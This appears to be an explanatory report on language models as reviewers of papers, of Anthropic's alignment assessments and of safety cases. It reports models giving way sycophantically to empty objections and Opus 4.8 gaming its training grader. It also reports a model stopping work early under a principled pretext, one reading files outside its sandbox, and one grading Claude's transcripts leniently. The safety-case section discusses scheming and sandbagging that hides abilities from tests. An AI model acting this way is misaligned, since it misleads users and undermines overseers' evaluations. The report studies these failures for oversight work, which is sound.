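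The average rise of 0.53 points is about twice what the same models added to a paper's score for coming from a world-leading lab. It was also about as large for rejected papers as for the best ones. Random variation between reviews can't explain the rise, because it would also have lowered some scores. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare the empty reply with a plain request to score the paper again, so some of the rise may come from asking twice. They also didn't test a reply that answered the criticisms properly, so the experiment doesn't show whether good replies raise scores more than empty ones.

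Human referees seem to respond at least partly to the substance of authors' replies. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), an analysis of reviews from 2024 and 2025, found that replies with evidence were more likely to raise scores than vague or generic ones. Most changes affected borderline papers. Other reviewers' scores also strongly predicted the changes, so human referees may give way to each other too. These are correlations, and better papers may give their authors more evidence to offer.

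Authors no longer have to write persuasive replies themselves. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes several systems that generate them, including RebuttalAgent, which tries to infer what the reviewer is thinking and writes a reply to persuade them. Other systems look up supporting literature for each point. If a confident tone alone can sway a model reviewer, these tools let every author produce it with little effort.

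A score that rises after a reply is also different from one that rises after a revision. Li, Gu and colleagues found higher scores for papers that had been revised in response to model reviews, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiment only the conversation changed.

### Learning or giving way

A reviewer is sometimes right to change its verdict after an objection. If it complains that a paper has no control group and the author points to the page that describes one, it should withdraw the complaint. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that counted sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases where a user challenged a model. The model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.66% of cases. Most of the changes therefore improved the answer, so the 58.19% figure is a poor measure of how often the model gave way when it shouldn't have.

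A test that separates the two needs both sound objections, which show why a wrong criticism is wrong, and empty ones, which only state that a correct criticism is wrong. To build it, a researcher could collect model reviews and have experts identify which criticisms are correct. The table gives invented numbers for one reviewer that receives 100 objections of each kind.

| | Verdict changed | Verdict kept |
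|---|---|---|
| Sound objection | 80 (learned) | 20 (ignored a good reason) |
| Empty objection | 60 (gave way) | 40 (stood firm) |

The *rate of unwarranted change* is the share of empty objections that change the verdict in the objector's favour:

$$u = \frac{\text{verdicts changed after empty objections}}{\text{all empty objections}}$$

Here $u$ is 60% and $w$, the corresponding rate for sound objections, is 80%, so the reviewer is only 20 percentage points more likely to change its verdict after a sound objection than after an empty one. Suppose a second reviewer has a $u$ of 5% and a $w$ of 30%. It rarely gives way to empty objections, but it also keeps its verdict after 70% of sound ones. A third reviewer with a $u$ of 10% and a $w$ of 75% is better than both, although it gives way more often than the second.

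The test also needs a control in which the user asks only for another review. If 8 of 100 verdicts rise in the control, the empty objections account for about 52 of the first reviewer's 60 changes. Wang and colleagues' experiment gives a $u$ of 81% to 89%, counting any rise in the score, but it has no control and does not measure $w$. That $u$ may slightly overstate how often the models give way, because a confident denial can prompt a reviewer to reread the paper and find a mistake in its own review.

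The share of unwarranted changes also depends on how common empty objections are. If half the objections are empty, 43% of the first reviewer's changes are unwarranted (60 of 140). If three quarters are empty, the share is 69%. Automatic rebuttals could raise it further by making empty objections more common, even if the reviewer's behavior stays the same.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, ran a similar test with multiple-choice questions. They took questions on which two models disagreed and challenged one model with the other's answer. The challenged model had been right in about half the cases, and in the rest the challenge gave the correct answer. The table shows how often, on average, eight models, including GPT-4.1 and several Llama models, switched answers.

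| How the other answer arrived | Switched when first right | Switched when first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own answer | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| From the user, with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| From the user, answer only, in neutral wording | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| From the user: "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% |

The models always did better than switching at random, because they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. But the most persuasive challenge was a casually worded assertion with no reasoning, which was more persuasive than a full argument. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with full reasoning than when it was worded neutrally and came with none. A good test of a reviewer should therefore include empty objections that look detailed, as well as blunt ones.

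Whether challenges help overall depends on how often the model was right at first. Suppose a model starts with 90% of its answers right, receives an opposing answer to each and switches at the rates in the table. Its accuracy would fall to about 68% when the two answers are shown side by side, and to 31% when it is told "The answer should be …". A model that starts at 50% would improve in both cases. Objections therefore do the most harm to reviewers whose criticisms are most often right. These models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to newer ones.

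A model reviewer could also give way without changing its score, for example by keeping a 5 but dropping its paragraph about a missing control. *SPINE* (2026) grades a model's replies to a user's false claim from 4, where the model keeps its correction and rejects the claim, to 0, where it asserts the claim as its own view. In between, the model may never endorse the claim but drop its correction without saying so. The test should therefore compare the written comments before and after the objection. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5 report, where the model revised its review after talking with staff, a reader would also need to know what the staff said.

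### Reviewers that are too harsh

A reviewer model that is trained or told to be harsh, in order to avoid flattery, may invent faults. Anthropic's assessment of Sonnet 5 gives weak evidence of this trade-off. Sycophancy fell, but what the company calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, increased slightly. That measures tone, though, and a discouraging review can be accurate. The test on published articles described earlier is better evidence that models can find fault too readily, since Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in almost all of them. Neither result shows that telling a model to be harsh makes it invent faults. A direct test would compare harsh and neutral requests on documents that experts have already checked.

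A harsher reviewer can find more real errors and still be less useful. In the earlier invented example of precision, the reviewer caught 7 of 10 flawed papers and wrongly flagged 18 sound ones, so 28% of its warnings were right. If a harsh request made it catch 8 flawed papers but wrongly flag 54 sound ones, only 13% of its warnings would be right.

A model can also look less sycophantic without judging better by stubbornly keeping its own answers. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted answers suggested by the user with how often they adopted answers from a source described as reliable. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong.

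| Adopted the suggested answer | From the user | From a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it was also much less willing to accept a correction from a source it had reason to trust. The two rates differ by only 6 percentage points for Opus 5, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. A model that knows more can reasonably rely more on its own answers, but it should still listen to good sources on the questions it got wrong.

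Instructions against sycophancy, which mentioned only the user, also made models less likely to follow reliable sources. The drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in deference to reliable sources (0.87 for the four current models). In smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues found and switched off a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy. The models then deferred less to users and kept most of their other abilities, but became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

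## How do AI developers use models to review their own safety reports?

The clearest public example comes from Anthropic, which publishes a system card with each major model release. The card's alignment assessment reports tests of whether the model misleads people, cooperates with misuse, hides its goals or undermines safeguards. For at least six releases in 2026, Anthropic had another Claude model review a near-final draft of the assessment and published the review under the heading "Claude's review of this assessment". The first was for Claude Opus 4.7. The others are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and in the cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

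### How the review works

For Opus 4.8, the reviewer was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that was not generally available. It received the draft and access to many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, including the vast majority of discussion about the assessment. It could also direct subagents, other model instances that each carry out a narrower task and return the results.

In the request, Anthropic said it wanted the draft to be a broadly accurate summary of its internal investigations. It asked the model to compare the draft with the internal discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortfalls, but not typos. Anthropic said it did not want to publish commercially sensitive information, details that could draw attention to ways of misusing a model, or claims it could not yet stand behind with reasonable confidence. It also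 asked for a short summary of the model's opinion that it could publish under the same limits. The wording has hardly changed from card to card, and Anthropic prints it in full, so outsiders can judge the request as well as the answer.

| Model assessed | Card published | Reviewer | Length of alignment section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 28 | Mythos Preview | 73 of about 246 pages |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30 | Mythos Preview | 31 of about 145 pages |
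| Opus 5 | July 24 | Mythos 5 | 41 of about 193 pages |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Mythos 5 | 49 of about 210 pages |

The model reviewed only the alignment section, which takes up between a fifth and a third of each of these cards. It did not review the sections containing the tests for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons, or the one containing Anthropic's conclusion about the overall level of alignment risk. A favourable review therefore covers much of the evidence on alignment, but not Anthropic's reasoning from that evidence to a verdict such as "very low" risk.

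### What the reviews found

Every review was favourable overall but contained criticisms. The Opus 4.7 review seems to have been the most general. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondary summary, Mythos Preview noted that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure, that they had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models, and that questions remained about evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic broadly agreed with these points.

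During training, an automatic grader scores many of a model's answers. In about one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what would satisfy the grader instead of what the task required, for example by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, but concluded that it had not led to more unwanted behaviour. In its review of the Opus 4.8 safety report, Mythos Preview wrote in response that no evaluation specifically tested for *training-gaming*, which roughly means doing whatever training seems to reward instead of what the task is for.

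The review's criticism is good, because if none of the tests could detect training-gaming, finding no bad results is weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements. But its list of key findings still gives the original conclusion without that qualification, so readers will find the qualification only if they also read the review.

Mythos Preview made two smaller points about the same draft. Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and Mythos Preview noted that the draft could have connected users' reports of this with internal evidence that the model knew it was taking a shortcut. It also asked the authors to confirm that a claim about transcripts from late in training held for the release version. It found no false statements and no sign of bad-faith omissions.

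The newer Mythos 5 found two main shortfalls in the draft card for Opus 5. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, although internal reports and early measurements suggested that it could pass on their claims without checking them. The draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. The published card lists overconfidence and retractions first among the themes in feedback from internal users, but the list includes no figures.

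Anthropic called the Opus 5 review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyse settings with several agents and develop new measures of overconfidence. Mythos 5 had also recommended that the card acknowledge the automated audit's limited coverage of such settings. In September, near the start of the next alignment assessment, Anthropic described that coverage as relatively thin. The review may have prompted this, or staff could have reached the same view on their own.

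The September review most clearly shows what access can add. Mythos 5 reported that the figures it spot-checked matched the underlying data and that the draft's cautious wording matched the company's internal confidence. Its reservations were about omissions. The draft described an incident in which a model read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during a test. Staff had internally grouped this incident with two others, which the draft covered only in aggregate. Mythos 5 also mentioned a borderline audit result that was within noise, and gaps in the list of things the audit might miss.

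Anthropic agreed with the review's broad conclusions but defended each of these choices. It said it needed permission from third parties to describe the two other observations, and that it considered neither as concerning as the incident it had reported. It said it left out the borderline result because it was within noise. It defended the gaps by arguing that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of tests could measure them well. These answers are reasonable, but outsiders can't check the first one. Still, without the review, readers would probably not have known that staff saw the three incidents as related.

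Several of these points depended on specific internal records. They are good evidence that the model did more than approve the draft, but weaker evidence that it found the most important problems.

### A copied review and a revised one

Anthropic reported that, during preparation of the Opus 4.8 review, Mythos Preview found information in Slack about its own review of the Opus 4.7 card and, by default, produced a very similar review instead of working from scratch. Anthropic then added a note asking the model not to read or anchor on discussions of earlier reviews and identifying places where it might come across them. Anthropic reported the same problem in the Sonnet 5 card and kept a similar note for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

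This earlier review concerned a different model and a different draft, unlike the earlier scores in the anchoring experiments. A new review could reasonably repeat some points, because successive Claude models share some faults and the same company wrote both assessments. But if the review stays much the same when the document changes, most of it can't depend on the document.

Anthropic could notice the problem because the two reviews were so alike. A weaker effect, such as a tendency to reach the same overall verdict or look for the same kinds of omission, would be much harder to see. The note also works only if the model avoids material it can still open. Later reviewers may know that material without opening it, because the published cards could be in their training data. Mythos 5.1, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, after the Opus 4.8 card was published.

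Mythos Preview revised the published Sonnet 5 review after a brief conversation with a person about what the section was meant to cover. In the caption, Anthropic describes two concerns from the original review, that the draft left out two regressions in how Sonnet 5 followed guidelines on messages to suicidal users, and that it said too little about the model leaking confidential information without being asked to.

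The first change seems justified if the conversation only settled the scope, since Anthropic had historically treated messages to suicidal users as outside the alignment section and the card has a separate section on suicide and self-harm. The second change is harder to judge. Mythos Preview investigated further and concluded that leaks were no more common overall than in earlier models. That addresses the worry that the problem had grown, but the report may still have discussed it too little, since a behaviour can matter even if earlier models did it just as often.

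Readers can't tell whether Mythos Preview learned something new or gave in, because Anthropic published the two original concerns but not the conversation. Publishing both versions with the conversation between them would let readers judge, though the company might have to redact parts of it.

The revised review still listed some problems with the draft. The draft did not fully cover a pattern that staff called "approval-shortcutting", and its text described fewer regressions than the internal list did, although a figure showed them all. The draft also didn't mention that most of the bad behaviour in the audit appeared only when testers tried hard to provoke it, which would have made Sonnet 5 look better. A reviewer would be less credible if the omissions it noticed all favoured the company or all hurt it.

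Mythos Preview also found one passage that was gentler than the internal version, and judged this to be within the authors' normal discretion. It didn't identify the passage, so readers can't decide whether they agree. The review ends by stating that Anthropic has reviewed the observations, but doesn't state that Anthropic has acted on them.

In the Opus 5 review, the text that Anthropic presents as Mythos 5's suggested report contains the sentence "We made revisions in response to this review." Any revisions must have followed the first version of the review, so the model may have written the sentence in advance or during a later round, or someone may have added it. The section on the review doesn't explain which happened or list the revisions. This is a small point, but readers need to know which statements are the reviewer's findings and which are Anthropic's account of its response.

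### What the request encourages

Anthropic begins its request with the result it hopes for, a "broadly accurate summary", and later asks whether the model considers the assessment a "fair summary". Mythos Preview called the Opus 4.8 draft a "broadly accurate and candid summary". Answers often reuse the words of a question, so the match alone doesn't show that the request influenced the verdict. But the request is similar to the reassuring one in the invented sabotage example, and the sycophancy experiments give some reason to expect models to lean towards a view the user has stated.

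In the request, Anthropic also asks the model directly for misrepresentations and omissions, and tells it that the company doesn't want to publish anything false or importantly misleading. This gives the model permission to criticise the draft, and it did. Asking only for faults might have produced a long list of trivial ones. The effect of the wording is unknown because Anthropic has not published reviews of the same draft made with differently worded requests.

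The limits on publication may matter more than the tone. The request lets the company leave out claims it doesn't feel it has substantiated, and the reviewer's public summary has to observe the same limits. This could exclude a worrying pattern that staff had discussed for weeks without confirming, which outsiders would probably want to know about. Readers can't tell whether the reviewer had no further concerns or had some that were too uncertain or too sensitive to print. There are good reasons to withhold some details, especially about misuse, but the reviewer could still report how many concerns it left out and of what kind.

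The request is to compare the draft with internal discussions, so the review checks whether the company's public account matches its internal one, which outsiders can rarely do. The internal account could still be wrong. If staff had misread a test, an accurate report would repeat their mistake, and the reviewer could correctly call it faithful to those discussions. Mythos Preview went beyond the comparison when it pointed out the missing test for training-gaming, but the request didn't specifically include looking for faulty experiments or weak inferences.

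An outside reader of the same Opus 4.8 card made different criticisms. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the card as particularly thorough and honest about its own limits, much as Mythos Preview did, but argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and the post argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. Mythos Preview had praised the draft for acknowledging that evaluation awareness might distort its results. Both could be right, because a company can acknowledge a problem and still underestimate it.

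### A reviewer from the same family

The LessWrong post also objects that the models used to evaluate Opus 4.8 come largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The objection also applies to Mythos Preview's review of the draft assessment. For that assessment, tools running on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how concerning they were, and researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. If the two Claude models tended to overlook the same kind of behaviour, Opus 4.7 could leave it out of the summaries, and Mythos Preview might not notice the omission when reviewing the resulting draft.

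The reviewing model may even share the fault that the report describes. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 showed significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which it did not always put into words. Anthropic considers the same habit a concerning trend in Opus 4.8. An alignment assessment is partly a search for hidden faults, and if shared training methods gave both models the same hidden fault, that could affect how the reviewer judges it. This doesn't mean that Mythos 5's later reviews were dishonest.

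Anthropic avoided the most obvious version of the problem, a model reviewing the report on itself. Mythos 5 stated in the September review that it was a different model from those under assessment, but those models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were its direct successors. A rival company's model would share less of their training, although it might share a general preference for model-written prose. Using one would also mean giving it access to internal Slack channels, which Anthropic would have obvious reasons to avoid. Anthropic could more easily give it only the draft, but the review would then lose most of its value.

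In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them, the first model to do so since Opus 4.7. This implies that Mythos 5, which reviewed the two most recent of these cards, did not show the bias. The comparison does not cover Mythos Preview, which came before Opus 4.7. If Anthropic again moves to a newer Mythos model, the next reviewer could be Mythos 5.1, which showed the bias.

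The effect could be larger or smaller for a report than for the transcripts in that test. It could be smaller because a reviewer of a system card has thousands of Slack messages to check it against, while a grader may have only a transcript's text and label. This should leave less room for a name to influence the reviewer. The effect could be larger because readers of a report also have to trust the company's judgement about which results matter, and a developer's reputation might affect that trust more than it affects the score of one conversation. Leniency towards text by Claude is also a separate effect from trust in Anthropic, so a test of one doesn't measure the other.

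To measure the effect of the developer's name, a researcher could replace Anthropic and Claude with another company and its model throughout a report, then compare the reviews. Some details, such as named tests and links to earlier reports, would have to change too, or the reviewer might recognise the source. The swap only works when the reviewer sees nothing but the report. Access to Anthropic's Slack channels makes these reviews useful, but it also reveals who wrote the draft, so a result from the text alone might not apply to a reviewer with that access.

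### How often does it miss something?

How much a favourable review in a system card should reassure readers depends on how often such a reviewer would miss a serious misrepresentation. The cards give no error rate, and nobody outside Anthropic knows it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a draft contains a serious misrepresentation, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. A clean review then lowers the chance to about 2% if the reviewer catches 80% of such misrepresentations, but only to about 8% if it catches 20%.

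The favourable verdicts don't show whether the model is a good reviewer. If Anthropic's drafts are honest, a good reviewer would approve all of them, but so would a reviewer that approved everything. The company could learn more by deleting a known concern from a copy of a draft and checking whether the review mentions it. It would need to test several drafts and concerns of different sizes, since a model might notice a missing headline result but overlook a missing caveat.

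To estimate how many problems a model's review missed, developers can also have people review the same draft independently and count the problems that both reviews find. Suppose the model finds 6 real problems and the people find 5, with 3 in common. The model caught 3 of the people's 5, or 60%. If it also caught 60% of all the problems in the draft, there are about 10 in total. The two reviews found 8 between them, so about 2 remain that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that a problem one reviewer finds isn't especially likely to be found by the other. In practice, both will tend to notice the obvious problems, so the true number missed would probably be higher.

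Repeated reviews by the same model would show how much the list of criticisms depends on chance. Each card contains only one published review. In the tests on withdrawn papers, models rarely found the same errors again over eight runs, although those were older models. If a second run on the Opus 5 draft had missed the problem with subagents, readers should expect that the first run missed things too. Checking every extra claim from several runs would take staff more time, but not much compared with the more than one hundred hours of expert time that went into the Opus 4.8 assessment.

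If a company runs several reviews, it should publish all of them or decide beforehand how to combine them. Otherwise it could publish only the most favourable one. Anthropic had at least one unpublished version of the review for each of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. It disclosed why it replaced each version, and its reason for replacing the copied review was plainly good. The risk comes from letting the company whose report is under review choose which version to publish.

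### Human reviews of the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic has also used human reviewers. In 2025, its Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to challenge the company's safety work, reviewed its pilot risk report. METR also reviewed the report and interviewed key employees.

Interviews can bring out things that nobody wrote in Slack. A reviewer can ask why the team dropped a test and follow up on a hesitant answer. A model's advantage is that it can search far more messages than a person has time to read, and compare individual claims in a long draft with the discussions behind them. It can do this in the last days before a release, when an outside organisation might not be able to finish a review. A model could also question staff. Mythos Preview did talk to someone about the Sonnet 5 draft, but that conversation came after its first review and concerned the scope.

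The Stress-Testing Team and a Claude reviewer are both inside Anthropic, so neither removes the commercial conflict of interest. But the Stress-Testing Team doesn't share Claude's training, and its members can object to how the company uses their work. METR is more independent, because it can publish a disagreement under its own name and would damage its own reputation by missing a serious problem. It still depends on Anthropic for access, which limits what it can see and gives it a reason to stay on good terms. Human reviewers' mistakes are less likely to match those of the model that wrote the summaries or the model under test, which is a reason to prefer them. Claude's lack of a published error rate is not a reason, because human reviewers of safety reports don't have one either.

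Recent events give some reason to use outside checks. In the September card, Anthropic writes that external evaluators, rather than its own alignment evaluations, caught the publicly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests and the milder case of a model reading files outside its sandbox. Because of uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

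A model that compares a draft with internal discussions can't find an incident that nobody inside the company has noticed. For example, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading the files, then searched its own records and found that Fable 5 had done the same earlier in the same evaluation. Before that search, a reviewer with access to every Slack channel at Anthropic would probably have found nothing about Fable 5's use of the exploit. Anthropic considers the behaviour mild, and the partner called it a borderline case.

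## Can a model judge the argument of a safety case?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewing one means judging whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whereas Anthropic mainly asked its model reviewers whether a draft matched the company's internal discussions. Engineers have written safety cases for more than fifty years, in fields such as nuclear power and healthcare, and some AI developers have begun to write them too. Tests of models as reviewers have mostly used safety cases for cars, medical devices and other engineered systems, not AI models. In those tests, models helped more with the layout of a case than with its reasoning.

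### What a reviewer has to check

A safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims that are easier to support. An argument explains why the sub-claims together establish the top claim, and evidence such as test results supports the lowest ones. Here is an invented case for an AI coding assistant, reduced to three steps:

1. In 300 test sessions, the assistant never revealed a password.
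2. Therefore, the assistant does not reveal passwords.
3. Therefore, it is safe to let the assistant work on the company's code, which contains passwords.

Suppose the document mentions elsewhere that the assistant keeps notes between sessions, and that every test session began with empty notes. Then the tests could not have caught the assistant saving a password in one session and showing it to someone else in a later one.

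A reviewer who checks only the structure will find nothing wrong, because each claim has support and none depends on itself. Checking each inference reveals two problems. With no leaks in 300 sessions, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 100 leaks a day if staff start 10,000 sessions daily. Step 3 also concludes that the assistant is safe because it does not reveal passwords, although it could still damage the code.

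The reviewer should also look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. A leak in real use would contradict step 2. If the test software recognised only some kinds of password, step 2 might still be true, but the tests would no longer support it. Finally, the reviewer has to check whether the evidence concerns the system that people will use. Here it doesn't, because the company tested an assistant without notes but plans to deploy one with notes.

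### The Goal Structuring Notation study

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review assurance cases, a wider category that includes safety cases and similar arguments about security. Two of the cases concerned driving systems, one an infusion pump and one the server software for instant messaging. All of them used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that links claims to the arguments and evidence beneath them. The researchers converted the diagrams to structured text and took four review criteria from the GSN standard, which lists them from easiest to hardest:

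- **Argument comprehension:** whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.
- **Well-formedness:** whether the structure has errors, such as circular arguments or unsupported claims.
- **Expressive sufficiency:** whether the argument is complete and clear enough to understand.
- **Argument criticism and defeat:** whether the premises together justify the conclusion, and which defeaters apply.

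The simplest prompt contained the safety case, an explanation of Goal Structuring Notation and one criterion. Another version added rules for reviewing in steps: name the element with a problem, describe the problem and suggest a fix. Under these rules, the model also had to look for duplicate labels when checking well-formedness and for defeaters when criticising the argument. The most detailed version also included a worked example of a human review. Four models that are now old, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered every prompt five times, which produced 960 reviews.

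The models also rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they agreed with one another about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Kappa can be low because raters give nearly everything the same score, and there were only four cases. Even so, these ratings give no evidence that the models could tell a stronger case from a weaker one.

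One of the researchers rated all the reviews, using guidelines agreed with a colleague, because there was no answer key. The researcher scored each review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on informativeness (how concretely it explained problems and fixes), coherence (how free it was of invented facts) and usefulness to the developer. The step-by-step rules helped a lot, improving the models' average scores across the three scales from between 2.9 and 3.6 with the simplest request to between 2.0 and 2.6. Adding the worked example made little further difference. DeepSeek-R1 did best overall, followed by GPT-4.1.

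The table compares the reviews of structure (well-formedness) with those of the argument (criticism and defeat), using the most detailed request. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Structure: informativeness | Structure: usefulness | Argument: informativeness | Argument: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.05 | 2.55 | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 1.20 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
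| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.65 | 3.50 | 1.20 | 3.55 |

Every model explained its criticisms of the argument more concretely than its criticisms of the structure. The rater still found the criticisms of the argument less useful, although the difference was very small for Gemini. The ratings come from one person, but they suggest that a model can describe an objection in convincing detail without helping the developer much.

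Structure is easier to check because it requires only the text. A reader can see that two claims have the same label without understanding infusion pumps, and an ordinary computer program could find every duplicate label. The models reliably found only about half or more of them. In the infusion-pump case, two claims were labelled G3. The claim that the pump guards against giving too little of the drug was supported, but the claim that it guards against giving too much was not. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the missing support, while Gemini wrongly reported that both claims lacked it.

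Judging the argument requires knowing what the evidence shows and how the system works. Even a perfect check of structure would pass the coding assistant's case despite its gap. People can also end up judging form. Yu and colleagues note that human reviewers who have to find an argument in hundreds of pages may comment mainly on its presentation.

The study's cases were also small, with at most 76 elements each, while the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The researchers couldn't supply the documents that their cases referred to, and the models wrongly reported some of these references as problems. Without the documents, a reviewer can't tell whether the evidence exists.

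### When a list of objections looks thorough

As an example of what DeepSeek-R1 could do, Yu and colleagues present one of its defeaters: the operational testing logs for a driving system might not support claims about both design and operation if they didn't cover both. Almost any safety case is open to an objection of this form, because incomplete evidence can always undermine a conclusion. For the coding assistant, a model could easily write that 300 sessions may be too few, that the tests may not cover every situation and that passwords may leak in unforeseen ways. All three points are fair, and together they look like a careful review, but none concerns the notes.

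Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to rate such objections automatically. They used 171 model-generated defeaters from Viger and colleagues' earlier study of a car's cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified a flaw, the claim affected and the reason the flaw mattered. The experts often disagreed, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.44. When they scored the reasons in the cruise-control defeaters, they agreed on 42 of 75, no better than chance.

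The automatic rater used BERT, an older language model rather than a chatbot, to turn each defeater into a list of numbers. Classifiers were then trained on the defeaters that the experts had scored alike. The rater's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84 out of 1. Because the training left out the defeaters that the experts had scored differently, this score is not directly comparable to the experts' agreement, which looks much lower. High scores were also common, so a rater that gave every cruise-control reason a 2 would have matched the first expert on 55 of the 75.

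A defeater can get a good rating and still be false. For example, "The tests began with empty notes, so they can't rule out leaks of saved passwords" includes a flaw, its location and a reason, so it could earn full marks even if the assistant kept no notes.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which applies to drones and other physical systems, proposes a standard form for recording objections. The form includes the rationale, the conditions in which the objection applies, the component affected, the severity and what would resolve it. This should make vague objections easier to spot, but a model can fill in a form fluently too. Rewriting the coding assistant's case so that the tests did include saved notes would be a stronger check. If the model still raises the same objections, it hadn't found the gap in the original case.

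### The case for scepticism

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that models can do this kind of work. Both work at NASA's Langley Research Center and are concerned with certifying aircraft and other safety-critical systems. They found 14 works, eight of which tested how well the models performed, and concluded that none of the tests showed that the method works.

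Some of the tests were quizzes on notation, such as how many kinds of element a diagram contains. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them doesn't show that a model can judge an argument. Other tests measured whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, a model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in these tests came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been recalling them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what real certification requires. Comparisons between models identified the best one but didn't establish whether it was good enough.

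Most of these criticisms also apply to the later study by Yu and colleagues. It used small published cases and had no answer key, although it included some recent cases to reduce overlap with training data.

Graydon and Lehman also object that some published "defeaters" are hazards. For example, "the power may fail" describes a way for a system to fail, and it is a flaw in the argument only if the argument depends on the power staying on. Engineers already search for such failures in a separate safety analysis, so it is unclear what a model's list adds. Having a human check the model's output does not settle the matter either, because supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a case, and nobody knows how well people supervise models.

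They suggest comparing models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) has seven categories, drawn mostly from published cases, that could form such a checklist. One of its examples of a hasty generalisation is concluding from two one-minute flights that a drone's battery will last eight minutes. A person with that list might well ask whether 300 sessions with empty notes resemble months of real use.

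Graydon and Lehman point out that tests have yet to show that language models find real errors in safety cases. This is more convincing than their argument that the models produce text without regard for truth. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't tell us how often a model's objections are correct, and newer models do find real errors in research papers.

### What human reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case

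The best way to judge an AI system's review of a safety case is to compare it with a human review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months.

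DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans ($S$) and basic awareness of its own situation ($A$) to cause severe harm ($H$). Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities, and lacking either one would be enough:

$$H \rightarrow (S \land A), \quad \neg S \lor \neg A, \quad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The argument is logically valid, so checking its form would reveal no fault. The reviewers instead questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers, although nobody had hidden anything. This is a good counterexample to DeepMind's top claim, which covers any severe harm, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about deliberate scheming. Another of their examples, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls below the $1 billion threshold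 for severe financial harm that the reviewers adopted.

The argument fails only if Gemini has both abilities, so its margin of safety depends on how likely the tests are to have missed both. If there is a 10% chance that they missed each one and the errors are independent, the chance that they missed both is 1%. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests could hide both abilities, which could raise that chance to nearly 10%. The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the tested behaviours, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the underlying abilities in real use. The coding assistant's case has the same weakness.

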